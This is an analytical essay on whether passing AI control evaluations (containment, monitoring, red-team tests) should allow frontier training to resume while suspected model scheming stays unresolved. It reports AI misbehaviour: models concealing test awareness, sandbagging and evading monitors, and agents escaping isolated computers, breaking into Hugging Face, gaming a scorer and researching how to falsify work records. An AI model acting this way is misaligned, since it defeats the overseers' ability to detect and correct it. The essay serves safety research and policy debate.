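# AI control evaluations as a condition for resuming frontier training when scheming remains unresolved

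## What a pause over scheming is and what could end it

An exit criterion is the condition a developer must meet before restarting AI training that it or a government has stopped. Setting one is difficult when the training was stopped because researchers think a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day, may have goals they did not give it and may be hiding them. The tests they know how to run have neither confirmed nor ruled out this suspicion, but someone, such as a chief executive, an auditor or a public authority, still has to decide what would be enough to resume. One proposal would let training resume without resolving the suspicion, once the developer has shown that its safeguards would hold even if the suspicion were correct.

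An AI system is scheming when it pursues goals its developer did not intend and hides this from its overseers. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), researchers at the evaluation group Apollo Research and elsewhere, add in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* that the pursuit must be strategic. A scheming system plans over several steps and behaves as its overseers want while it is likely to be caught. The definition applies whatever the hidden goal is. It excludes a model that makes a mistake or openly refuses an instruction.

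A pause is a halt, by one company or many, to some or all training, testing or use of the most capable models. It can be narrow. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company stopped only the workloads that did not yet comply with its new safeguards.

Control means safeguards meant to prevent serious harm even if the model is trying to cause it. It consists of containment and monitoring. Containment puts technical limits on what a model can reach or change, such as running it on isolated computers without internet access. Monitoring means checking the model's actions, and its reasoning where that is readable, so that people can step in. A control evaluation tests whether these safeguards hold against a red team, which is a group of people or AI models that act as a hostile model and try to defeat them. Similarly, a firm that cannot tell whether its bookkeeper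 is honest can require a second signature on every payment, then hire an outsider to try to steal from it. This tests the signature requirement but doesn't show whether the bookkeeper is honest. Evidence about the model's own aims and dispositions is called alignment evidence.

Balesni and colleagues sketched how a control evaluation might run. A blue team describes the safeguards and argues that they suffice. A red team then proposes a harm it thinks the model could still cause and an attack that would demonstrate it. If a judge decides that the harm is serious and the attack fair, the red team attempts the attack. If the safeguards fail, the blue team has to improve them and a new round begins. The process ends when the red team has no proposal left that the judge will accept. Balesni and colleagues warned that nobody had tried the procedure extensively in practice.

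The result would go into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### Why the suspicion may never lift

Researchers can catch a scheming model with honeypots, staged situations in which a model with hidden goals would have a strong reason to act on them. If the model acts on such goals, the developer has clear evidence of scheming, but if it doesn't, the developer can't conclude that it has none.

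A passed test is weaker evidence against scheming if a schemer would often pass it too. Suppose researchers initially put the chance that the model schemes at 10 per cent, and a well-meaning model would pass 99 per cent of the time. If a schemer would pass only 20 per cent of the time, a pass lowers the chance of scheming to about 2 per cent. If a schemer would pass 95 per cent of the time, a pass lowers it only to 9.6 per cent.

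There are reasons to expect something nearer the second case. As Balesni and colleagues point out, a schemer may take the honeypot for a test. It may also believe the opportunity is real but decide it isn't worth the risk of discovery. Or it may act on only a small share of good opportunities, one in ten thousand in their example, in which case a thousand honeypots would have less than a one-in-ten chance of exposing it. For the last two reasons, even a model that could not recognise tests might pass them while scheming.

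Most of the data concerns evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that it is being tested. In a March 2026 post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI described part of the training of o3, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. This part was aimed at capabilities and came before any safety training. During it, the share of alignment-test samples in which the model's reasoning mentioned that this was an alignment test rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent, although the training included no alignment tests. The share stayed at zero on capability tests, so the model had not simply learned to mention tests everywhere. Reasoning about grading and oversight has grown similarly in more recent training runs at OpenAI.

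Later safety training changed this reasoning in a way that is hard to interpret. In one test, which tempts the model to falsify a log, reasoning about grading and oversight fell from 54.9 per cent of samples at the end of capabilities training to 2.7 per cent in the released model, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. The model may have learned to behave well for the right reasons, or it may have learned to leave such thoughts out of its written reasoning. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they are still working on a way to tell which happened, and a developer with a paused training run would need one.

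*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a project of LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute, is a newer measurement that asks models directly whether they are looking at a test. Twelve models judged 746 records of conversations and agent sessions, some from tests and some from real use. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model scored highest within each of the three closed model families (Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's). These scores do not continue the series from o3, which counted unprompted remarks. Li and colleagues treat theirs as an upper bound, since a model that cannot tell the difference when asked is unlikely to notice it unasked. They also concede that the method assumes honest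 answers, an assumption that neither they nor earlier researchers have tested.

Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 voices awareness of being tested significantly more than the company's earlier models did. In its June 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic noted that such awareness does not always appear in what the model writes.

By September 2026, Apollo Research, an outside tester, had discounted its own favourable result on GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's most capable release. Apollo saw little misbehaviour, but the model showed awareness of the test so often that Apollo concluded the low rates "do not provide substantial evidence" about its alignment or misalignment, as quoted in the newsletter Transformer. Transformer is a harsh critic of the Astra launch, but OpenAI agrees on this point, and its system card lists evaluation awareness among the limits on what its alignment tests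 can show. For the preceding model, GPT-5.6 Sol, Apollo's *Scheming research* lists a July finding of no evidence of substantially higher risk than the baseline models. That comparison helps little if the aims of the baseline models are also in doubt.

None of these findings shows that any particular model schemes, or that the question can never be settled. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, might one day reveal an intention that is not visible in the model's behaviour, but in 2024 Balesni and colleagues described safety arguments based on it as nascent and mostly unvalidated. A company that has to decide within weeks or months cannot count on interpretability to settle the question.

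### Three arguments, and the one that remains

The usual division of safety cases about scheming comes from the same 2024 paper. Its authors break the risk into factors:

P(serious harm from scheming) = P(the model can scheme) × P(it will, if it can) × P(serious harm, if it does)

They doubt that anyone can put reliable numbers on these factors, but the formula helps show which one an argument is meant to make small. A developer can argue that the first factor is small because the model is unable to scheme. It can also argue that the third is small, either because the model could not do serious harm even if it schemed with no safeguards in place, or because safeguards would stop the harm.

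While models were weak, developers could easily argue that they were unable to scheme, and mostly relied on that argument. Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues could still make it for models of the Gemini 2.5 generation in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. It is much harder to make for Astra. OpenAI reports that, when testers instruct it to, the model can underperform on tests without detection and sometimes evades the company's monitors. Following such instructions is not the same as scheming on its own initiative, but it weakens the claim that the model lacks the skills.

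The claim that the model could do no serious harm even without safeguards is weaker, and a developer could hardly make it about Astra. OpenAI rates Astra at the Critical level of cyber capability, which means that with suitable tools and access it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step guidance.

Not knowing a model's aims also weakens both inability arguments. Each depends on tests that show the most a model can do, and a scheming model has a motive to underperform deliberately (sandbagging). A developer that cannot rule out scheming therefore cannot fully trust a low score.

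That leaves the middle factor, whether a capable model would scheme. Balesni and colleagues allow alignment evidence as support but say that a safety case cannot yet rest mainly on it, because researchers disagree about how to make a strong argument from alignment and whether one is possible at all. OpenAI's system card, by contrast, calls the model's alignment the primary lever against misbehaviour and monitoring an additional layer of protection. Its evidence includes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. This is good reason to think that Astra misbehaves less often, but it does little to show whether a model has given up a bad aim or become more careful, which is the main point in dispute during a pause for suspected scheming.

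The control argument assumes the worst about the model's aims, so it works without knowledge of what they are. It sets the first two factors to 1, so the entire risk equals the third, which safeguards can reduce and a red team can test. Once a model is capable and its aims are unknown, this is the only core argument still available. It may still fail, because a red team's failure to break the safeguards is little evidence of safety if the model is better at breaking them. Balesni and colleagues knew of no reliable way to show that the red team is better than the model. A developer would therefore want a safety margin in case the model is more capable than the red team.

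### What the coordinated pausing scheme left open

Proposals for pausing have said much more about stopping than about resuming. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes five steps for frontier developers. First, developers, or auditors on their behalf, test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. Second, if a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and on similar models. Third, other developers are notified and pause their own related work. Fourth, the developer, perhaps with outside help, analyses the capability and puts safety precautions in place. Finally, the developers resume work, provided they have reached "certain safety thresholds".

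The paper does not specify those thresholds. It treats the danger threshold, at which developers stop, and the safety threshold, at which they restart, as counterparts, and suggests setting the second higher, so that a model would have to pass a more demanding and more varied set of tests than the one it failed. Beyond that, Alaga and Schuett expect whoever makes the decision to have discretion and to judge each case on technical, social and organisational factors. Under a voluntary pause, each developer decides alone. Under a contract between developers, they decide together, and in the remaining versions of the scheme an auditor or a regulator decides.

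This vagueness is tolerable for dangerous capabilities, because the test that triggered the pause is at least a starting point for the test that ends it. A pause over scheming has no such starting point. Harder and more varied tests of the model's behaviour have the same problem as the first set, since a scheming model has reason to pass them all. Alaga and Schuett call for the developer to contain the model during the pause, but the idea of making proven containment and monitoring the condition for ending it came later.

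Three years later, companies' statements have much the same gap. At the launch of Astra, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the company would not let its ability to monitor alignment decline beyond "a certain level", and would hold off on scaling until it regained enough confidence. He did not say what that level was, as Transformer objected.

### Resuming training and releasing a model

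Alaga and Schuett list four things a developer might pause: developing the model (including fine-tuning), deploying it, giving access to similar models already in use, and publishing related research. A developer can resume one without the others. For example, it might resume training under tight containment but release nothing for a year, or keep selling an older model while training of the next one is paused.

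A model kept inside the company can still do harm, however. Balesni and colleagues describe several ways this could happen: a model working on the developer's own research could disable its safeguards, corrupt the data that will train its successor, or spoil safety research without anyone noticing. Models now often run code and use other tools during training itself. An exit criterion for training therefore has to cover the developer's own computers and staff. OpenAI's arrangements for Astra before its release suggest what such a criterion could include. OpenAI says it encrypted saved copies of the model and tightened access to them, monitored all tool use with alerts to people who could stop the work, and required the model to pass alignment tests before internal use. Release raised further concerns, including members of the public trying to talk the model into helping with crimes.

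A red team can examine a model before its release, but it also can't examine the model that resumed training will produce. The developer can test its safeguards only against the model as it stood at the pause, and further training is meant to make that model more capable. A control result stops counting as evidence above some level of model capability, called its capability ceiling. An exit criterion for training has to state where that ceiling lies and require the developer to stop and test again before the model reaches it.

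## The case for resuming once control has been shown

The case for using control as a criterion for ending a pause starts from an argument made before the pauses of 2026. In Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris argue that alignment and control are separate lines of defence, and that a scheming model can cause a catastrophe only if both fail. They were giving general advice to AI developers, but their argument also applies to a pause.

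### A limit that does not depend on the model's aims

The first two factors in Balesni and colleagues' formula multiply to the chance that the model schemes, which leaves:

P(serious harm from scheming) = P(scheming) × P(safeguards fail, given scheming)

"Fail" means that the model gets past the safeguards and does serious harm. Since P(scheming) is at most 1, the risk cannot be more than the second factor, the probability of failure if the model is scheming.

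Suppose the safeguards would fail against a scheming model 2 per cent of the time. If one researcher thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the model is scheming, she should put the risk at 0.02 per cent. If another thinks the chance is 50 per cent, he should put the risk at 1 per cent. Their estimates differ by a factor of fifty, but both have to accept that the risk is at most 2 per cent, because that is the risk if the model is certainly scheming. If both would resume training at 2 per cent, they can agree to resume without settling whether the model is scheming.

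Improving safeguards can also reduce the risk more than running another behavioural test. If the chance of scheming is 10 per cent and the safeguards have the same 2 per cent chance of failing, the risk is 0.2 per cent. A passed test that lowers the chance of scheming only to 9.6 per cent would reduce the risk to 0.192 per cent. Halving the safeguards' chance of failing instead would reduce it to 0.1 per cent.

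Whether a developer can leave the scheming question open depends on how much risk is tolerable, which the formula does not specify. A 2 per cent chance of catastrophe is high, and a regulator might accept no more than 0.1 per cent. Safeguards that fail 2 per cent of the time would then be too weak on their own, and the developer would have to show that the chance of scheming is no more than 5 per cent. That requires alignment evidence, which the criterion was supposed to make unnecessary.

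An exit criterion also has to specify the chance of failure over the whole run it permits. If the 2 per cent refers to one month of training and the months are independent, the chance that a scheming model gets past the controls at least once in a year is about 22 per cent.

Taken literally, the formula would let a developer resume training a model it knows to be scheming, but Greenblatt and Shlegeris want control mainly for the period before a developer first catches a model trying to cause harm. They count catching it as a success, and they think a shutdown until someone has a credible solution becomes far more likely afterward. Their argument therefore applies better to a pause prompted by suspected scheming than to one prompted by proven scheming.

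### Harm from models that are not scheming

The formula leaves out every harm that involves no scheming. Balesni and colleagues set aside catastrophes from human misuse, along with misalignment too mild to cause one. A developer deciding whether to restart has to put the missing harm back:

P(serious harm) = P(scheming) × P(serious harm, given scheming) + P(no scheming) × P(serious harm, given no scheming)

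The added term can be larger than the original one. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of scheming, and its safeguards fail against a schemer 2 per cent of the time. If a model that is not scheming still has a 3 per cent chance of doing serious harm, the total risk is 0.2 plus 2.7, or 2.9 per cent, which is above the supposed limit of 2 per cent. The added term makes up more of the total as scheming becomes less likely.

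The total risk is a weighted average of the two conditional risks, so it cannot exceed the larger of them. If safeguards work at least as well against a careless or overeager model as against a hostile one, the 2 per cent limit on the total still holds.

The Hugging Face incident gives some reason to expect this. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated computers and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed mainly interested in how the test's automatic scorer worked, and less in stealing the answers. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the inquiry, published under the same title, adds that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026)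 explains the incident by four patterns, none of which requires a hidden long-term aim: cheating for reward, persistence on tasks that looked impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents taking over one another's goals.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, told Fortune in July 2026 that the incident showed no sign of scheming. A month later, METR reported that agents had researched ways to falsify the records of their own work because they wrongly believed the scorer would read them. Trying to fool an automatic grader is close to hiding something from an overseer, so the incident is harder to distinguish from scheming than his remark suggests. METR's judgement is also limited, because the three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and left much of the reading to AI agents that they call often unreliable. Greenblatt was one of the three, so the inquiry is not wholly independent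 of the people who made the case for control.

The uncertainty about motive matters less for containment than for alignment evidence. Isolation that keeps a hostile model off the internet also keeps off one that is only optimizing for a better score. A developer that checked only for scheming might reasonably have concluded that its agents were not scheming, and the break-in would still have happened.

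Still, safeguards tested against a schemer won't always work as well against other models. A schemer tries to avoid detection and waits for a good moment to act. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and a red team that prepares for one patient adversary might not be ready for hundreds of persistent ones that share what they learn. Misuse needs separate evidence, since a test with a hostile model does not show what happens if a person steals the model and runs it elsewhere.

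A developer also cannot assume that harm without scheming will be minor. In the lecture series *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, says that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. He thinks the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, with the main differences being that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles and did not aim to take over completely. Even if he overstates the likeness, an exit criterion should cover attacks by models that pursue ordinary goals by bad means, and the developer should estimate the risk of such attacks separately.

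### Testing safeguards and testing motives

The most persuasive reason to prefer control is that people can test it now. A red team can check whether safeguards hold by attempting what the model is able to do. Scheming is harder to test for because it depends on the model's goals, and good behaviour is not enough to show what those are. OpenAI, which has worked with Apollo Research on detecting scheming, says the field is unprepared for models that recognise when they are being tested or trained and whose reasoning people cannot read.

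A red team that gets through also shows engineers a particular gap, which they can close before the next attempt, whereas a honeypot in which nothing happens gives them nothing to repair. When OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments before its October restart, the agents found previously unknown flaws, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed them.

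Greenblatt and Shlegeris think control is about as hard to evaluate as a company's security against human attackers. In their view, evaluating it takes careful work by competent people with strong support from the developer, but no scientific breakthrough. They also expect developers to agree on standards of evidence for control more easily than for other approaches. Such agreement would help if several companies paused together and had to restart under the same rule.

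The contrast is real but not as clean as it first looks. Besides a red team that is better than the model, Balesni and colleagues list three assumptions behind a control argument:

- Neither the red team nor the team defending the safeguards has an incentive to spoil the evaluation.
- The safeguards keep working for as long as the model is in use, and nobody steals the model or tampers with it.
- The developer has seen what the model can do at its best, with no deliberate underperformance.

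The last assumption makes the case depend on the model's motives again, since a schemer may sandbag when the developer measures it against the red team. Greenblatt and Shlegeris acknowledge this problem and think developers can manage it for early powerful models but not for arbitrarily powerful ones.

A red team also cannot try an attack it cannot imagine. In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats limits on an AI's options as a second way to prevent harm, alongside shaping its motives. He sees superhuman strategies, meaning routes to power that humans would not come up with, as the central difficulty with such limits. Measurability is therefore a reason to favour control only while people, with whatever AI help they trust, can still think of the attacks that matter. Within that range the argument seems to hold up well, because control, though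 hard to measure, is much easier to measure than a hidden motive.

### A pause that can end

Suppose a developer may not resume training until it proves that its model isn't scheming, and nobody knows how to prove that. Its staff have no task they can complete to end the pause, and the developer falls further behind every month that competitors keep training. It may then abandon the pause openly or evade it, for example by describing the next large run as an experiment. A control evaluation gives the staff work they can finish, and if they succeed, the developer can resume training without breaking a promise.

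A similar worry came up in a dispute among writers on AI risk in the autumn of 2026. The blogger Scott Alexander supports a global pause but objects to telling companies and countries to stop on their own "with no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway". Zvi quotes this and rejects it in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. He holds that people building something that might kill everyone need a very good reason to carry on. If he is right, the lack of a way out may simply reflect how dangerous the technology is, and providing an easier one would be a mistake.

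The pauses of 2026 are consistent with the argument but don't test it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning (training by reward) on models meant for release, during which the company strengthened its research environments and ran its own attacks on them. A later pause, in September, ended on 1 October after the break-out exercise. OpenAI chose conditions it could meet in both cases, so neither shows how long a company would keep to a condition it couldn't meet.

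OpenAI's conditions also covered more than control. In August it kept its largest planned run on hold partly to gather more evidence of alignment, and it describes monitoring, alignment and security as three safeguards that reinforce one another. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, but calls full safety cases an aspiration. Conditions for resuming can evidently include some evidence of alignment and still be achievable, as long as they don't require proof.

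A pause can have an achievable exit condition that is unrelated to safeguards. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends pauses in which one company stops first and resumes if the others do not follow. Its staff move to alignment and product work in the meantime, which should make the pause cheaper. Such a pause can end without a control evaluation, so the need for an achievable exit does not by itself favour making control evaluations the condition for resuming.

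Meeting a control criterion gives a company reason to think that training is safer at the restart than it was at the stop. Rivals' refusal to pause gives no such reason, and it is also awkward to act on. Geoffrey Irving says that a conditional pause requires companies to respond to ambiguous evidence about what others are doing, which is a kind of evidence they tend not to act on. A company can establish for itself whether a red team broke through its controls, and the result is less ambiguous.

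A developer losing money during a pause has a strong incentive to choose a test it can pass, or to stop attacking its safeguards once the results look good. In October, METR and Redwood Research said they had not verified OpenAI's repairs to weaknesses they had found in a separate review. If the developer sets the test, runs it and judges the result, the condition for resuming training may be easy to meet because the test is weak.

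Greenblatt and Shlegeris expect that developers will eventually build models so powerful that control becomes too burdensome or impossible to evaluate. A control criterion, applied honestly, would keep training of such models stopped for as long as that remained true. Greenblatt and Shlegeris would accept this, since they hope to delay uncontrollable AI for as long as possible.

### Research during a pause

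Some people think a long pause would also hold up the research needed to end it. *AI 2040*, a proposal for managing advanced AI, would have developers stop at a high level of capability and use the AI they have to study alignment before going further. The economics blogger Nicholas Decker, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Nicholas Decker In Hell*, doubts that this would work. He compares alignment to aviation safety, where engineers find a fault such as metal fatigue, require inspections for it and go on to the next one. He thinks researchers will not discover anything deep without contact with the systems themselves. If he is right, researchers need to build stronger models to learn how to align them, and control would make the risk of doing so bearable.

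OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks exposed new kinds of failure that the company's existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to write new evaluations and add safeguards, then restored limited access.

But OpenAI learned this by using a model it already had. A pause on training does not have to stop such use, and in August the company continued smaller training runs while its largest one was on hold. Its experience supports keeping a pause narrow and letting researchers work with the newest existing model, but it is much weaker support for training the next one.

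A calculation by Greenblatt and Shlegeris also gives a reason not to hurry. They consider a body of research that would take people 30 years and make all earlier work obsolete, and they assume that preparing the safeguards takes three months. An AI that speeds up research 30 times would finish in 15 months, including the preparation. One that speeds it up 3,000 times would need less than four days after the same three months. The faster AI would save about a year, and it might be far more dangerous. The numbers are illustrative, and a developer whose paused model is too weak to speed up research much would gain more from a stronger one. But if the paused model is already a capable researcher, the need for research is a reason to use it and delay training a stronger one.

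Another weakness of the comparison with aviation is that a model, unlike an aircraft, may learn which faults its inspectors look for. Christiano says that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Astral Codex Ten asks readers to picture Decker enslaved in Hell by slow-witted demons who beat him for every mistake and escape attempt. He would soon stop making mistakes, but he would still want to leave. Researchers working with stronger models could therefore fix one fault after another without finding out whether the models' aims had changed.

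The need for research is therefore the weakest reason for restarting, but it makes control evaluations useful before any restart, because a developer that wants the model's help with alignment during the pause already needs safeguards against sabotage.

### How far the estimate can be wrong

The limit is only as good as the estimate of the second factor, the chance that safeguards would fail against a scheming model. Developers can't observe that chance directly. They infer it from what a red team managed to do, and the red team may have missed something. Greenblatt and Shlegeris, two of the method's leading advocates, think that if a control evaluation puts the chance of catastrophe, given scheming, below 1 per cent, the actual figure is probably more like 5 to 20 per cent. That range is their judgement, not a measured error rate.

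Applied to the formula, it gives these risks of serious harm from scheming:

| Chance that the model schemes | If safeguards fail 1% of the time | If they fail 5% of the time | If they fail 20% of the time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 10% |
| 100% | 1% | 5% | 20% |

If a developer reports a 2 per cent limit on the chance that control fails, that limit has to allow for errors in the evaluation, so the red team must succeed in well under 2 per cent of its attempts. If the true chance of failure is nearer 20 per cent, whether the model is scheming matters much more. The risk would be 0.2 per cent for someone who puts the chance of scheming at 1 per cent, and 10 per cent for someone who puts it at 50 per cent. A person willing to resume training at a risk of 0.2 per cent could well refuse at 10 per cent.

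## The cases for demanding more and for demanding less

Most people in this dispute accept that containment and monitoring are worth having, but they disagree about whether passing a test of them is enough to restart training. Some would also require evidence about the model's aims. Others would not accept any control result as grounds for restarting, and a third group thinks developers should not have to pass such a test at all.

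### Asking for alignment evidence as well

In *Should we control AI instead of aligning it?*, Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, answers no. He supports control as a backup in case a model that seems aligned is not, because monitors are cheap and have almost no downside. But he doubts that control can justify using a model the developer doesn't trust, and a decision to resume training based only on control evidence would depend on that justification.

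Leike's doubt is about elicitation, getting a model to show the most it can do. A developer can't know how much protection the safeguards give without knowing how good the model is at getting past them. The red team may overlook a strategy or fail to bring out the model's full ability, especially on loosely defined tasks such as sabotaging research. Leike grants that elicitation could be easier than alignment, since the red team only has to estimate an ability and can often score whether an attack worked. He still thinks developers can't say how large their safety margin is. He would rather they solved alignment, partly because nobody knows how well control will work on superhuman models.

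Leike wrote that control added little at the time because models did not yet pose much risk from misalignment. That part of his case is hard to maintain after the break-in at Hugging Face.

Demanding alignment evidence need not mean demanding proof. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research assess four claims, which Zvi sets out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developer's intentions.
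- Demanding tests and red teams do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during use inside the company.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The claim about training would add most to a control result. Investigators can check it against training data and records instead of relying on the behaviour of a model that may recognise tests. It still wouldn't show what goals the model has, because a model might learn an unintended goal from rewards that looked harmless. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) goes beyond control by requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, although the company relies mainly on containment and monitoring at that stage.

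A defender of the control criterion would ask what alignment evidence the developer must produce. Requiring evidence that is easy to produce, such as another behavioural test, adds little, but requiring evidence that is hard to produce brings back a pause that no one can end.

A reasonable middle course would let alignment evidence block a restart but never replace the control requirement, because a honeypot can expose scheming but can't rule it out. If Apollo found that training had rewarded subversion, training would stay stopped, and if it found nothing, the safeguards would still have to hold against a hostile model. Defenders of control would concede little, since they already treat a caught schemer as a reason to stop. This would not satisfy Leike, who wants developers to build a model they can trust.

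### Harm that nobody notices

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks control addresses the smaller part of the danger. In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025) he accepts that the chance of an early powerful model scheming successfully might be between 2 and 20 per cent, but he expects most catastrophes to come from "slop, not scheming". In his scenario, a company builds a model roughly as able as a person and asks it how to align a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. The model returns research that looks fine but is wrong. The company can only test the research by building the superintelligence, so it goes ahead and builds one.

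In one of his variants, the model flatters the researchers with clever arguments that their favourite ideas will work. In another, they ask it to attack its own proposal, and it produces reassurances with fatal gaps. A commenter on the essay explains why alignment research might suffer more than other work. Training by reward favours answers that graders like, and when graders can't check an answer properly, it favours those that play to their biases. AI systems do best in areas such as mathematics and programming contests, where checking is easy, so a model could make real discoveries there and still do poor alignment research.

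Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10 per cent chance that an early model schemes and causes a catastrophe. If it doesn't cause one, there is a 60 per cent chance that a later, stronger model will, because the alignment research was wrong. The total risk is then 64 per cent. Perfect control of the early model would lower it only to 60 per cent, while halving the later risk would lower it to 37 per cent.

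Buck Shlegeris replied that this was a fair account of control's limits but a poor reason to neglect control. He thinks stopping early schemers from escaping, or from carrying out large-scale sabotage of research, deserves a substantial share of safety work. About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that they had identified their disagreement but had not debated it. Wentworth expects scheming by early models to be unlikely or fairly easy to fix, and Shlegeris expects the opposite.

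Shlegeris treats getting useful research out of a scheming model as part of control, but he concedes that he and his colleagues have mostly studied sudden, concentrated catastrophes. Slow sabotage is harder to test. It is obvious when a red team has broken out of an isolated computer, but to score an attack on a research project, the judge has to know what the project would have found without the attack.

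Bad research produced in good faith is a different problem, and alignment evidence that rules out hidden goals would not solve it either. In one of Wentworth's variants, someone examines the model and concludes that it isn't scheming, but its research still fails. His objection therefore supports also requiring that people be able to check a model's safety research before a developer uses it to justify building a stronger model.

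A defender of the control criterion can accept this and reply that a restart based on control evidence permits training only up to the capability ceiling, and that Wentworth's catastrophe happens only if someone goes past it. That is a good answer for the run in question. But a developer that reaches the ceiling will want a new argument for continuing, and the model it has been controlling may have written much of that argument.

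### Whether a pass takes the pressure off

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, studies the conditions under which states might relax a joint limit on AI training. He expects companies with money at stake to put great effort into satisfying the condition, whatever its purpose. Under a control criterion, they would assign their best people to isolation and monitoring. Training would restart once that work succeeded, even though the developer might know no more about aligning the model than it did when it stopped.

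One commenter on Wentworth's essay fears that if control prevents small disasters, people may not become alarmed enough to take alignment seriously before a model arrives that can get past the controls. Another argues that companies will be at least as eager to use controlled AI researchers to make models more capable as to align them, so alignment research would never catch up.

Shlegeris answered that the second complaint would count against anything that gives AI developers more options during that period, though he accepted that it might still be right. A critic replied that the complaint counts against most alignment plans that don't include a pause on superintelligence. Shlegeris then said that control "isn't a complete game plan" and isn't presented as one. This is awkward for anyone who wants control to end a pause, because if the critic is right that alignment needs a pause at some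 point, a developer that restarts as soon as its safeguards pass may give up time that alignment research needs.

Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes progress on safety, which he defines as the ability to develop new levels of capability safely, from the ability to evaluate risk and the ability to hold development back. By his definition, better containment is progress on safety, at least for models it can contain. Leike would call this progress less lasting than progress on alignment, since developers may have to replace their safeguards as models improve.

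The reply to the worry about pressure is that an alignment condition would also distort a developer's work. A company that can restart only after its model passes alignment tests has an incentive to keep training until it passes, and the model may just learn to recognize the tests. If a company games a containment test, a second red team can expose this by finding the hole in the containment, but it is much harder to expose a company whose model has learned to look aligned.

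Neither camp has offered figures on whether control work takes staff or money away from alignment work. Companies could supply them, since they know how many people they assign to each. A regulator worried about this could also require a developer to maintain a minimum amount of alignment work after training resumes.

### Refusing to restart on control evidence

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long argued that advanced AI could cause human extinction, want a halt that no control result could end. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) gives their reasons. It argues that AI progress does not stop at the human level, that a superintelligence would very probably pursue goals, very probably the wrong ones, and that people could not survive this. It concludes that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's,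 the expected outcome is extinction.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, turn this into a draft treaty led by the United States and China. It would ban any new training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in total. States would have to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. By their estimate, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴, so some completed runs already exceed the limit. The treaty would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence. People could keep using existing AI during the halt, which might last for decades.

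They give several reasons for preferring a halt over a test that developers could pass. They write that nobody knows how to align advanced AI, "including regulators or an international standards body", so no authority could set the right test. The hardest problems will probably appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure, which rules out learning by trial and error. Stopping may also become harder as chips spread and AI speeds up AI research, so a government that let training restart might be unable to stop it again.

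Those who demand more consider even a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable. They note that the nuclear industry guards against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. Repeated approvals could reach that level quickly, because risk accumulates across restarts, as it does over the months of a single run. Five runs with scheming models, each with a 2 per cent risk, carry a combined risk of about 10 per cent, though each restart might look tolerable to the person approving it.

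A related objection is that a test which developers can pass becomes a licence. Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* argues that if safety measures will always leak, industry standards and executive orders only enable companies to build more powerful systems in the hope that someone finds a real solution in time. Leike, then at OpenAI, told its author that nothing in the real world is perfect but some solutions are good enough. Supporters of a ban reply that no leak is acceptable when the system could kill everyone. A control criterion could also easily be the kind of ineffective compromise that MIRI's 2024 communications strategy warns will result when strong laws go through the usual political bargaining.

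Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, goes further. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, published in September 2026, he wrote that merely slowing down would do nothing about the threat of extinction. He would prohibit superintelligence worldwide while letting other AI development continue.

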